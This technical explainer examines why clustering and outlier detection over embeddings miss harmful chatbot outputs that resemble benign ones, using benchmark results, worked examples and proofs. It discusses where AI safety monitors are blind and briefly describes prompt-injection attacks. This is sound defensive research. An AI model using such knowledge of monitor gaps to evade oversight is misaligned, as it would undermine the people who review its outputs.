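# Limits of unsupervised clustering for detecting harmful AI outputs that resemble benign ones

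## What clustering does and what it is asked to detect

Clustering methods sort items into groups by similarity, without examples of what the groups should be. A company that runs a chatbot collects far more replies than its staff can read. An algorithm can gather similar replies into a few dozen or a few thousand groups, and a reviewer can then read a handful from each. Reviewers hope that harmful replies will form their own groups or stand apart from the rest, and sometimes they do. Clustering has trouble with benign-looking harmful outputs, which break a stated policy but lie among acceptable outputs in the representation that the algorithm uses.

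"Harmful" here means harmful under some policy, and policies differ. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, forbids using them for political campaigning (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). A leaflet for a town council candidate therefore breaks Anthropic's rules, although it is ordinary work for a campaign volunteer and nothing in its wording marks it as a violation.

### From text to clusters

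Clustering algorithms work on numbers, so each text is first turned into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that a language model computes so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. "The train is late" and "The train has been delayed" should be near each other, and a soup recipe far from both. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022), a tool for finding the topics in a collection of documents, explicitly assumes that documents on the same topic are semantically similar. That assumption is reasonable for sorting news articles, but it does not imply that embeddings will separate harmful texts from benign ones.

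K-means is the simplest of the common algorithms. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres, for instance on k of the items. It then repeats two steps: assign every item to its nearest centre, and move each centre to the mean of its items. It stops when the centres hardly move. The manual of a Python software library, scikit-learn's *Clustering*, gives the quantity that k-means tries to make small:

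Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of item i and μⱼ is the j-th centre, so the sum adds up each item's squared distance to its nearest centre. Take five items whose embeddings are the single numbers 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10, with k = 2. Starting from centres at 1 and 10, k-means ends with the clusters {1, 2, 5} and {9, 10} and a total of about 9.2. Starting from 1 and 5, it ends with {1, 2} and {5, 9, 10} and stays there, with a higher total of 14.5. Practitioners therefore run k-means several times from different starting centres. In both runs, k-means has to group the 5 with one of the pairs, although it sits apart from both.

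Density-based clustering groups items in crowded regions and labels sparse items as noise. DBSCAN, the classic version, needs a distance and a minimum number of neighbours within that distance. If the distance is 1.5 and one neighbour is enough, the numbers 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10 form the clusters {1, 2} and {9, 10}, and the 5 is noise. A single distance works badly when some groups are tighter than others, so HDBSCAN, a later version, examines all distances and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of them. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, recommend HDBSCAN for exploring unfamiliar data, partly because it can leave points unclustered. They also concede that intuitive ideas of a cluster are poorly defined and depend heavily on context.

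HDBSCAN requires the user to set a minimum cluster size, which affects whether it can detect rare harms. If the minimum is ten, a group of nine near-identical harmful replies far from all other traffic does not form a cluster. HDBSCAN labels them as noise, along with all other outliers.

### Outlier scores and the grading of detectors

An outlier score measures how far an item lies from the rest of the data and is computed without harm labels. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for finding unusual texts by their embeddings, compares several ways to compute one. The nearest-neighbour method uses the distance from an item to its closest neighbours. Among the five numbers above, the 5 scores 3 and the others score 1. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around an item and around its neighbours, so a point just outside a very tight group can still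 stand out. An isolation forest cuts the space up at random and counts the cuts needed to separate an item from the rest; an outlier needs few. All three measure some form of rarity, which is a poor stand-in for harm because a chatbot's only reply about bell-ringing may score high while the thousandth copy of a scam message scores low.

Evaluating any such detector requires labels, at least on a test set. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a detector flags 50 replies, 15 of them harmful.

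| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful items that the detector flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| False positive rate | Share of benign items that the detector flags | 35 of 980, or 3.6% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | 15 of 50, or 30% |

Accuracy is a misleading measure when harm is rare, because a detector that flags nothing would classify 98% of these replies correctly. *Classification*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, warns about this problem.

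Recall, false positive rate and precision all depend on the score threshold for flagging a reply, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random benign one. If two harmful replies score 3 and 6 and three benign replies score 1, 2 and 5, the harmful reply scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Google recommends AUROC for comparing models when the data are roughly balanced, but chatbot traffic seldom is. If only one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and recall and false positive rate stay as they are in the table, precision falls from 30% to about 2% while AUROC does not change. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore produce a review queue that is almost entirely false alarms.

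### Three uses, and the case for doing without labels

Researchers apply these tools to AI outputs for three purposes. The first is to group many outputs by similarity so that people can survey them. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used k-means to cluster embeddings of chatbot responses, then had GPT-5-mini, a language model, describe each cluster from samples. The responses had already been judged harmful, so clustering only had to sort the harms into kinds, not find them. The second purpose is to score how much of an outlier each output is, which yields a ranking but no groups. The third is to measure how widely a model's answers to a single prompt vary in meaning, known as semantic entropy. To do this, a researcher gives the model the same prompt many times and groups the answers by meaning. Success at one purpose is weak evidence of success at the others.

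All three are attractive because nobody has to specify the harms in advance. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, and people can only label harms they have already thought of. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) starts from this problem. It measures how closely changes in a model's behaviour on real user prompts match individual training examples, then clusters the similarities. The clusters included formatting changes, verbosity and contaminated training data, though nobody had specified what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues give the same reason for building Clio, Anthropic's system for clustering conversations with Claude.

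*Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) notes that k-means clusters have no interpretable labels and that the analyst must know the number of clusters beforehand. In its own method, a language model summarises each user's goal before the embedding step, then merges and labels the resulting clusters.

### A proposed monitoring pipeline

Prakash (2026), in *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic*, an opinion article on the IEEE Computer Society's website, describes how a company might cluster its model's exchanges with users. The company logs each prompt and reply, along with any safety flags, and removes personal data. An embedding model converts each prompt and its reply, joined together, into one vector; embedding the reply alone is simpler but loses the user's side of the exchange. A method called UMAP, designed to keep neighbours together, compresses the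 vectors to a few dimensions because distances carry little information in very high dimensions. HDBSCAN then finds the clusters.

To describe the clusters, BERTopic picks out characteristic words. Grootendorst's formula gives word t in cluster c the weight

W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / f(t))

where tf(t, c) is the word's count in the cluster, f(t) its count across all clusters, and A the average number of words per cluster. Let A be 10,000. If "password" occurs 50 times in one cluster and nowhere else, its weight is about 265, using natural logarithms. If "the" occurs 500 times there and 20,000 times overall, its weight is about 203, so "password" ranks higher despite being ten times rarer in the cluster. A person reads the top words and some sample logs, and names the cluster, perhaps "leaks of personal data".

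The pipeline does not assess harm until it computes a risk score for each cluster from toxicity and jailbreak flags already attached to the logs (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). Reviewers start with the highest-scoring clusters, so if the existing filters miss a kind of harmful output that looks benign, its cluster gets a low score and is reviewed last. Prakash advises having safety experts label a sample from every cluster, which could catch such a miss. Her demonstration used 500 examples from ToxicChat, a public dataset, with equal numbers of benign, toxic and jailbreak items. Ordinary traffic would probably contain a much smaller share of toxic and jailbreak items. She gives no recall or precision for the demonstration, so the design's detection rate is unknown.

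### How a harmful output can resemble benign ones

Two outputs can share a topic but differ in purpose. An explanation of how a town elects its council and a leaflet urging people to vote for one candidate use many of the same words, such as "ballot", "ward", "candidate" and "turnout". Anthropic's policy allows the explanation but not the leaflet. An embedding that arranges texts mainly by topic will put them close together, and a cluster named "local elections" will contain both.

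A legitimate task can also carry harmful content. Suppose a publisher's policy forbids revealing the end of an unpublished novel, and a user asks a model to translate a letter that reveals it. A system that groups conversations by task will put this translation with all the others, and a detector that looks only at the task will pass it. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models notice such content. They combined 1,357 passages that violated OpenAI's usage policy with nine tasks that complied with it, such as translating, polishing and summarising. On the translation task, the models produced harmful responses for 51% of the passages on average, so outputs of this sort are easy to obtain.

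Sometimes each output is harmless on its own, but together the outputs break the rules. Tamkin and colleagues describe many accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation violated the policy, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation that did. Clustering helped because the requests were so alike that they formed a large group, and staff then investigated the accounts. If someone splits a forbidden project into a few dissimilar requests, those requests will not form such a group.

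Finally, an output can match benign text in style while its meaning is false or implicit. "The museum opens at nine" and "The museum opens at ten" differ by one word, but they can't both be true. "What a punctual railway" is praise or mockery depending on whether the train came. Cao and colleagues encountered both problems in their tests. Spotting false political claims may require outside knowledge, and hate speech often works through sarcasm or cultural references.

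### Missing labels and missing information

Clustering fails in these cases for two reasons, which need different remedies. One is that labels are missing, so the data separate into groups but don't show which group is harmful. Cao and colleagues found that spam forms compact, separate clusters in the embeddings they tested. An analyst can solve the problem by reading five messages from such a cluster and labeling it.

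When information is missing, the representation does not contain what distinguishes harmful items from benign ones, so labels alone cannot help. Cao and colleagues give the example of a one-line post that calls everyone in the #MeToo movement racist. They write that without the speaker's intent or the surrounding conversation, it is unclear whether the post is hate speech, and its embedding lies among those of normal posts. In the extreme case, an item is equally likely to be harmful whatever its embedding, so any score computed from the embedding alone has an AUROC of 0.5, however many labels were used. In most real cases, the embedding retains only part of the distinction.

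A poor result from an unsupervised detector does not by itself show which of the two is at fault. *Text-ADBench* (2025) reports the average AUROC of ten outlier detectors on one collection of text messages containing spam. With BERT, an older language model, the average was 60% or 80% depending only on how the researchers condensed the model's output into a single vector. With a retrained version of the larger model LLaMA-2, it was 92%. The messages were the same each time, so the higher scores show that their text contained signs of spam. The weakest embedding had either lost those signs or kept them in a form that outlier scores do not pick up. Training a classifier on that embedding with labelled messages would help to tell which, because good performance would show that the embedding had kept the signs. The same experiment would fail for the museum's opening time with any embedding of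 the sentence, because the sentence does not contain the correct hour.

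## How harmful text ends up among benign text in embedding space

Many harmful texts contain at least part of what makes them harmful, but that part accounts for little of the distance between their embeddings and those of other texts. Clustering algorithms and outlier scores use only these distances. If most of the distance comes from topic, style and the people a text is about, a clustering algorithm will group a harmful text with the benign texts that share those properties.

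### From words to distances

An embedding model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each. In modern models this vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". Pooling then combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole text. *Text-ADBench* compares three ways of pooling: taking a plain average, taking a weighted average, and using only the last token's vector. Using the last token's vector detected unusual texts best in most cases.

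Averaging token vectors dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose ten tokens of a 200-token reply are harmful. If replacing them with benign wording moves each of their vectors by a distance D and leaves the other 190 unchanged, the average moves by at most D/20. K-means uses squared distance, which here is at most D²/400. In practice the neighbouring token vectors change too, so the true figure will differ, but a long harmless text around a short harmful passage still pulls the embedding towards those of other harmless texts.

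Training determines which differences between texts produce large distances. Developers commonly train embedding models on pairs of texts so that those with related meanings lie close together and unrelated ones lie far apart. This procedure doesn't refer to a policy on harm. Instructions for getting into your own router after losing the password share their subject and most of their words with instructions for getting into a neighbour's, so training on similarity of meaning does little to push the two apart. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language models, likewise expect a general-purpose encoder to place texts by topic, domain and what they ask for.

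Squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so in an idealised embedding, where each property varies in its own direction, it splits into parts:

‖x − y‖² = (topic difference)² + (style difference)² + (harm difference)²

If two replies differ by 10 in topic, 2 in style and 0.5 in harm, their squared distance is 100 + 4 + 0.25, and harm contributes about 0.2% of it. If they had the same topic and style, their distance would be only 0.5, which may be less than the usual distance between two benign replies on that topic.

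### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates. Benign replies giving security advice form a cluster centred at (0, 0), normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Replies about cooking form a similar cluster centred at (10, 0). A harmful reply explaining how to break into a neighbour's router lies at (0, 0.5).

K-means with k = 2 places its centres near (0, 0) and (10, 0). The harmful reply, at (0, 0.5), has a squared distance of 0.25 from the first centre and 100.25 from the second, so k-means puts it in the security cluster. Density-based clustering would do the same, because the benign replies are 88% as dense at that point as at the centre of their cluster.

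An outlier score gives a misleading answer. Take the distance from the cluster's centre as the score. The share of benign security replies that lie farther out than a distance r is

P(distance > r) = e^(−r²/2)

and for r = 0.5 this is e^(−0.125), or about 88%. The score therefore ranks the harmful reply as unusually normal. Someone reading the cluster from the most unusual reply downwards would get through 88% of the benign replies before reaching it. To be among the most unusual 5%, it would have to lie about 2.4 units from the centre. If all harmful replies lay at (0, 0.5), a random one would outscore a random benign security reply only 12% of the time, so the AUROC within the cluster would be 0.12, well below chance.

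Asking for more clusters may not help. Suppose there are 500 cooking replies, 490 benign security replies and 10 harmful ones, and that the harmful ones are now farther out, grouped around a point 2 units from the benign security centre. The analyst sets k = 3. Giving the ten harmful replies a centre of their own would lower the total squared distance by

(10 × 490 / 500) × 2² ≈ 39

Cutting the security cluster in half through its middle would lower the total squared distance by about 500 × 2/π, or 318, because a cut through the middle of a normal distribution removes a share 2/π of the variance in that direction. Since k-means minimises this total, it will cut a benign cluster in half and leave the harmful replies mixed in with their neighbours. A separate centre for the ten harmful replies would lower the total more only if they lay nearly 6 units out, farther than practically any benign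 reply. A reviewer who reads five random replies from the undivided security cluster has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten.

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, which makes a small difference even harder to detect from distances. Suppose benign replies vary independently in 768 coordinates, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Their squared distances from the centre average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. If harm shifts a reply by 3 units in one direction, its squared distance rises by only 9 on average, and an outlier score based on distance has an AUROC of about 0.56. A detector that measured only position along that direction would reach 0.98. These figures are only illustrative, because coordinates in real embeddings are neither independent nor equally spread, but they show that harmful replies can be hard to detect by distance even when one direction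 in the embedding separates them clearly from benign ones.

### Six collections of unwanted texts

Cao and colleagues tested outlier scores on real texts. In each of six labelled collections, they treated one class as unwanted and discarded most of it, so that it made up between 2.9% and 4.5% of the collection. The detectors received all the texts together, with no labels and no set of texts known to be benign. A company with unreviewed chatbot logs is in a similar position.

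Cao and colleagues combined eight embedding models with eight detectors. Three of the models, ada, small and large, are OpenAI embedding models. BERT, MiniLM and stella are smaller models that anyone can download. The other two are versions of Llama and Qwen, text generators that the researchers adapted by averaging their internal vectors. The detectors include the nearest-neighbour method, the local outlier factor and the isolation forest. They also include ECOD and COPOD, which flag texts with extreme values in individual coordinates. COPOD also accounts for how the coordinates vary together. The researchers ran every combination five times and averaged the AUROCs. The table gives the best result for each collection at the detectors' default settings.

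| Collection | Unwanted texts | All texts | Best AUROC | Embedding and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 146 | 3,578 | 0.964 | OpenAI large, COPOD |
| COVID fake news | 53 | 1,173 | 0.954 | OpenAI large, nearest neighbour |
| SMS spam | 144 | 4,969 | 0.882 | OpenAI ada, ECOD |
| LIAR2 (false statements) | 62 | 2,130 | 0.792 | OpenAI ada, nearest neighbour |
| Hate speech (tweets) | 124 | 4,287 | 0.642 | OpenAI small, nearest neighbour |
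| OLID (offensive tweets) | 21 | 641 | 0.559 | OpenAI small, nearest neighbour |

If the scores of wanted and unwanted texts follow normal curves of equal width and a reviewer accepts a false positive rate of 5%, an AUROC of 0.964 corresponds to a recall of about 82%, and an AUROC of 0.642 to about 13%. At the lower recall, the reviewer of the hate-speech collection would read about 224 flagged tweets to find 16 hateful ones and would miss the other 108.

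These are also the best of 64 combinations, and identifying the best requires labels. Someone without labels would have to choose an embedding and a detector in advance and would usually do worse. For OLID, even the best result, an AUROC of 0.559, may be luck. With only 21 offensive tweets among 641, random scores give an AUROC within about 0.06 of 0.5 about two-thirds of the time. When Cao and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings, the best OLID result rose to 0.647, from a one-class support vector machine (a detector that draws a boundary around most of the data) on the ada embedding. On the same embedding, the tuned detector scored only 0.50 on hate speech and 0.45 on LIAR2, so its OLID result is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

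### Why spam stands out and hate speech does not

Spam has conspicuous surface features. One email in the collection advertises painkillers without a prescription, doubles or scrambles letters in almost every word, and includes a string of garbled web addresses. It lies at the edge of the data on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. Cao and colleagues attribute the compact clusters of spam to such repeated patterns, including links, phone numbers, odd spacing and heavy punctuation. By contrast, hateful and offensive tweets, whose harm often depends on tone or context, are scattered among normal ones in all eight embeddings.

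Their evidence for compact and scattered groups comes from t-SNE maps. This method reduces many coordinates to two and can distort distances and group sizes. The AUROCs do not depend on the maps but agree with their overall pattern.

A detector that scores well on false claims may not have picked up the harm itself. Outlier scores reached 0.954 on COVID fake news but 0.792 on LIAR2. In the COVID collection, the true items came from verified outlets, while the false ones came from tweets, posts and articles containing misinformation. Cao and colleagues think the detectors picked up differences in tone, phrasing and structure. They might therefore miss a false claim written like a news agency report. The benchmark's LIAR2 items are statements that professional fact-checkers rated either "True" or "Pants on Fire". The true and false statements differ less in style, so a detector would need to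 know the facts to tell them apart.

Outlier scores can fail even on spam, probably because spam messages cluster tightly. The nearest-neighbour method scored only 0.17 on SMS spam with OpenAI's large embedding, far worse than chance, while COPOD scored 0.68 with the same embedding. Spam messages that copy one another have very close neighbours and so get low outlier scores, while an ordinary message to a friend may resemble nothing else in the collection and get a high one.

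An AUROC well below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the ranking turns 0.17 into 0.83. On hate speech, COPOD with the stella embedding scored 0.30, which means that hateful tweets tended to have less extreme coordinates than normal ones, much like the harmful reply at (0, 0.5). Flagging the tweets with the least extreme coordinates first would have given 0.70, better than the best unreversed score of 0.64. The stella embedding therefore contains some information about which tweets are hateful. But labels are needed to tell whether to reverse the ranking, because the same detector and embedding scored 0.93 on email spam without reversal.

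### How much the choice of embedding matters

A better embedding helps most when the unwanted texts already have a recognisable form. With tuned settings, the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.77 on email spam with BERT and 0.97 with MiniLM, although MiniLM has about a fifth as many parameters. On hate speech, the same method ranged from 0.47 with stella to 0.64 with OpenAI's small model. OpenAI's large model, with twice as many coordinates, scored 0.63. In Cao and colleagues' timings on the email collection, MiniLM took under 4 seconds, OpenAI's large model 206 seconds and Qwen 746 seconds. A company that wanted only to catch crude spam would gain little from the slower models. No model in the comparison would have made unsupervised detection of hate speech reliable.

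The comparison has three main limits as evidence about AI outputs. First, its texts are emails, phone messages, news items, statements and tweets, all from collections made for other purposes. Chatbot replies, harmful or not, are usually well spelled and fairly uniform in style, so they probably offer fewer of the surface signs that distinguished spam. Second, OLID contains too few offensive tweets for fine comparisons. Third, all eight embedding models date from 2024 or earlier. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2026), a paper on finding unusual texts, describes newer embedding models with billions of parameters, including a Qwen series from 2025 built for embedding. The Qwen model that Cao and colleagues tested was an adapted text generator, so their results may understate what current models can do.

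### When the detector starts from benign texts only

*Text-ADBench* appeared in July 2025, and its August 2026 revision covers 12 collections, 33 embeddings and 12 detectors. Its embedding models also date from 2024 or earlier, but it tests more of them, including versions of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters that were trained further for embedding.

*Text-ADBench* gives detectors an easier task than Cao and colleagues did. Its detectors learn from normal texts alone, then score a mixture of normal and unusual texts. Because the training data contain no spam, a spam message cannot seem normal just by resembling other spam. On the SMS collection, which both benchmarks use, the nearest-neighbour method averaged 75% over all embeddings in *Text-ADBench* and reached 95% with the best one. In the mixed data of Cao and colleagues, it never exceeded 57%, even with tuning.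 Differences between the embeddings may explain part of the gap. A company with unreviewed logs could not easily reproduce the *Text-ADBench* set-up, because someone would first have to check that the training texts are benign, which is a form of labelling.

The best AUROC for each collection depends heavily on what makes a text unusual there.

| Collection | Normal texts | Unusual texts | Best AUROC |
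|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (five sets) | One class of encyclopedia entry | Four other classes | 97.9–99.9% |
| Enron | Emails from two busy accounts | Emails from accounts with a single email | 99.2% |
| Reuters | News on two business subjects | News on other subjects | 99.2% |
| SMS spam | Legitimate messages | Spam | 95.4% |
| SST2 | Positive sentences from film reviews | Negative ones | 85.2% |
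| Web of Science | Psychology abstracts | Abstracts from other fields | 80.9% |
| 20Newsgroups | Posts in 19 discussion groups | Posts offering things for sale | 74.6% |
| IMDB | Positive film reviews | Negative ones | 73.4% |

Most of the top results involve a change of subject or source. The film reviews are a closer parallel to benign-looking harmful outputs, because a positive and a negative review can discuss the same plot and actors in similar vocabulary but reach opposite verdicts. The for-sale posts may be hard for a related reason, since an advertisement for a used hard disk shares its subject with a discussion of hard disks and differs mainly in purpose. The psychology abstracts show that texts on different topics are not always easy to separate, although the result there is still better than on IMDB.

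Like the figures from Cao and colleagues, these are the best scores from a large search. The nearest-neighbour method reached its 73.4% on IMDB with one embedding, but averaged 56.8% over all embeddings. The best of three more elaborate neural-network detectors reached 59.2% on IMDB. Across all 12 collections, the nearest-neighbour method's best scores had the highest average.

The choice of embedding made a large difference on some collections and little on others. The averages given earlier for spam messages belong to the Reuters news articles. On the spam messages, ten detectors averaged 42% or 52% with BERT, depending on pooling, and 91% with the best LLaMA-2 embedding. On IMDB, the averages ranged only from 44% to 56% across all 33 embeddings.

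*Text-ADBench* also tested Mistral by prompting it with 100 normal texts at a time and asking it to rate how unusual other texts were. The prompted model reached 73% on IMDB and 82% on SST2, while two detectors using Mistral embeddings did no better than 55% and 56% on the same samples. The distinction was evidently present in the reviews, and a model of the same family could use it, but distances between embeddings barely reflected it. On one of the DBpedia sets, the embeddings did better, reaching almost 100% compared with 50% for the prompted model. LLaMA-3, prompted in the same way, reached 81% on SST2 but only 50% on IMDB, so prompting was unreliable even for reviews.

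*Text-ADBench* includes no hate speech dataset, and sentiment is only an analogy for harm. Its results support the narrower conclusion that embeddings can separate subjects almost perfectly while poorly separating different attitudes toward the same subject.

### What the clusters follow when every text is a hard case

Outlier scores show whether unwanted texts are unusual, but not which texts an algorithm groups them with. In *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection*, Otey, Biester and Wilson (2025) examined these groupings for texts that a trained classifier had misclassified, including hateful comments that look harmless and harmless comments that look hateful.

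For English, they used comments from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube that people had rated for hatefulness. Removing the neutral ones left 7,497 supportive and 4,792 hateful comments. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 85% of these and tested it on the rest, where it classified 89.3% correctly. They then clustered the 196 comments it misclassified.

They ran k-means on four representations of these errors, choosing the number of clusters separately for each. The first was the vector the trained classifier computes just before its prediction. The second was an embedding from Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a family of general-purpose models for comparing sentences. For the third, a language model described linguistic features of each comment that might have led to the error, and SBERT embedded the description. The fourth joined the second and third.

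Clustering the SBERT embeddings sorted the comments mainly by the group of people they were about. In one of the 20 clusters, every comment concerned gender, and in another, 86% concerned race. The eight clusters built from the classifier's own vectors instead followed the classifier's predictions, and each mixed comments about many groups. For 96.6% of the comments, the classifier's prediction matched the most common prediction in their cluster, compared with 65.8% in the SBERT clusters.

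DistilBERT had been trained on comments labelled as hateful or supportive, so the distances between its vectors mainly reflected that difference, while SBERT had no such training and its distances mainly reflected the subject of the comment. But DistilBERT's vectors group texts by the label it predicted, and here every prediction was wrong. One cluster that it classified as hate speech consisted almost entirely of supportive comments, so a reviewer who relied on the clusters would have repeated the classifier's mistakes.

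Otey and colleagues also tested whether people could make sense of the clusters. They showed volunteers four comments from one cluster and one from another, and asked which did not belong. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The volunteers were right on 67.6% of the questions for the SBERT clusters, but on only 27.8% for the classifier's clusters. The clusters people understood best were therefore arranged by subject and were little guide to hatefulness. A cluster making sense to a reviewer is poor evidence that it separates harmful texts from benign ones.

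In Levantine Arabic, the general-purpose embeddings failed even to group texts by subject. The researchers clustered 106 tweets that a classifier had mislabeled and found no pattern in the SBERT clusters, where volunteers picked the odd one out only 12.5% of the time. The SBERT model was trained on Modern Standard Arabic, which differs from Levantine in spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure. When the researchers clustered descriptions of the tweets' linguistic features instead, volunteers picked correctly 31.6% of the time, perhaps because the descriptions were in the standard language. A company that monitors many languages may therefore get readable clusters in some and nearly arbitrary ones in others.

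The study is small. It uses one collection and one classifier per language, and the average English SBERT cluster has about ten comments. Its data includes only errors, so it cannot show how the same methods would arrange ordinary traffic.

### Asking an embedding for a different property

Some newer embedding models accept an instruction about which aspect of a text to represent. Damianakis and Psounis used one to study prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. They sorted attacks into six classes by how the attacker built them. One class contains text formatted to look as if it came from a more trusted source. An attacker can use the same construction to request many different things, so grouping attacks by subject would not recover these classes.

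They told the embedding model to represent how each attack was constructed rather than what it asked for, clustered the results without labels, and then compared the clusters with their six classes. Their measure corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. In general form, such a measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (perfect agreement − chance agreement)

The score is 0 on average for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match. The instructed embeddings scored about halfway between the two, clearly higher than those from the same model without the instruction. The researchers did not retrain the model, so the instruction alone accounts for the improvement.

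This weakens the claim that clustering must always follow topic. An analyst who can describe the relevant property may be able to make the embedding reflect it more strongly without labelling any examples. However, having to describe the harm in advance removes some of the appeal of unsupervised clustering. The experiment used only attacks, so it measured how well clusters separate kinds of attack, and the recall for attacks hidden among benign texts remains unknown.

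## What unlabelled data cannot determine

Missing labels and missing information each set a limit that no algorithm can overcome, and each limit has a short proof.

### Why embeddings cannot show which group is harmful

Suppose a chatbot's replies fall into two clear clusters. The 600 replies in cluster A explain how to take common medicines, and the 400 in cluster B give tips on horse races. Two companies run this chatbot: a pharmacy that forbids betting tips, and so considers B harmful, and a bookmaker that forbids medical advice, and so considers A harmful. Both companies have the same 1,000 embeddings of these replies, and a program that reads only the embeddings will flag the same replies for both.

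No such program can serve both companies well. Let a be the share of cluster A that it flags, and b the share of cluster B. At the bookmaker, its recall is a and its false positive rate is b. At the pharmacy, its recall is b and its false positive rate is a. Adding up recall minus false positive rate for the two companies gives

(a − b) + (b − a) = 0

Flagging replies at random gives a difference of zero on average, so if the program beats chance at one company, it does worse than chance by the same amount at the other. If it flags all of cluster B and nothing else, it makes no errors at the pharmacy, but at the bookmaker it misses every harmful reply and flags every benign one. Likewise, an outlier score that ranks replies with an AUROC of 0.9 at one company has an AUROC of 0.1 at the other.

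The program can identify the harmful cluster only with an added assumption, usually that harmful replies form the smaller group, lie in sparser regions or lie farther away. The embeddings cannot confirm any of these assumptions.

Assuming that the smaller cluster is the harmful one gives the right answer for the pharmacy but the wrong one for the bookmaker. The assumption is less reliable than the rarity of harm in most traffic suggests, because ordinary traffic also contains many small harmless clusters, and harmful replies sometimes form a large one, as the requests for spam keywords did in Anthropic's data.

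Looking for harmful texts in sparse regions works poorly when those texts copy one another, as spam messages often do. Estimates of sparseness can also be wrong. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that neural networks trained to estimate an input's likelihood often assign a high one to certain outliers.

The distance between clusters A and B is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which one is normal. Someone has to decide that. Even then, the assumption that harmful outputs lie far from normal ones fails for benign-looking harmful outputs, which by definition lie near them. Either company could find out which cluster is normal by reading one reply from each, which is why even a few labels can be so useful.

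### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A well-known theorem also limits clustering, but it concerns how points are grouped, not which group is harmful. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered functions that take the distances between two or more points and return a partition, which puts each point in exactly one cluster. He proved that no such function has all of these properties:

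- Scale-Invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible partition, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between clusters leaves the clusters unchanged.

Scale invariance and richness conflict even with two points. There is only one distance between them, so a scale-invariant function must group them the same way whatever that distance is, but richness requires it to join them at some distances and separate them at others.

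With more points, the proof needs Consistency. Suppose a function with all three properties sorts four points. By Richness, it puts all four in one cluster for some distances and splits them into the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} for others. Consistency then implies that it returns one cluster whenever all distances are small enough, say at most 1, and the two pairs whenever distances within pairs are small enough and distances between them large enough, say at most 1 and at least 10. Now let the distances within pairs be 0.05 and those between them 1. All are at most 1, so the function returns one cluster. Multiplying every distance by 10 gives 0.5 within pairs and 10 between them, so the function now returns the two pairs, which violates Scale-Invariance.

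Any two of the properties are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. This method violates only Richness if it stops when a chosen number of clusters remains, only Scale-Invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and only Consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance.

K-means also lacks Consistency, which matters for detecting rare harms. In Kleinberg's version, each centre must be one of the points. Suppose 100 benign replies all lie 1 unit from one another, and ten harmful replies lie 0.1 from one another and 1.1 from every benign reply. With k = 2, the best centres are one benign and one harmful reply, so the harmful replies get their own cluster. Now suppose the benign replies split into two halves of 50, with distances of 0.1 inside each half and all other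 distances unchanged. The best centres are now one in each half, with a total squared distance of about 13, compared with about 51 for one benign and one harmful centre. The harmful replies no longer get their own cluster, although none of their distances have changed. A company that keeps k fixed could miss a harmful group in the same way if its ordinary users' requests became more sharply divided.

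The theorem does not settle whether clustering can detect harm. It does not involve harm labels, and a clustering function with all three properties would still give the pharmacy and the bookmaker the same unlabelled clusters. It also does not imply that an algorithm will group any particular dataset badly. Spam can form a distinct cluster even if the algorithm lacks some of these properties on other data.

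Researchers also dispute whether a good method should have Consistency. Pulling points together can create two tight groups inside one cluster, and a consistent method must still return them as one cluster. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a tree of nested clusters, which can contain both the original cluster and the new groups. It adapts the three properties to trees, adds the requirement that the numbering of the points should not affect the result, and proves that infinitely many methods satisfy all four. Every such method finds clusters that are separated widely enough. That guarantee does not help with harmful replies that lie among benign ones, and the tree's branches, like ordinary clusters, have no labels to show which are harmful.

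### How overlap limits every detector

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of harmful and benign replies differ in an embedding space. If 30% of harmful replies and 10% of benign ones lie in some region of that space, the difference for that region is 0.2. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest such difference over all possible regions. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

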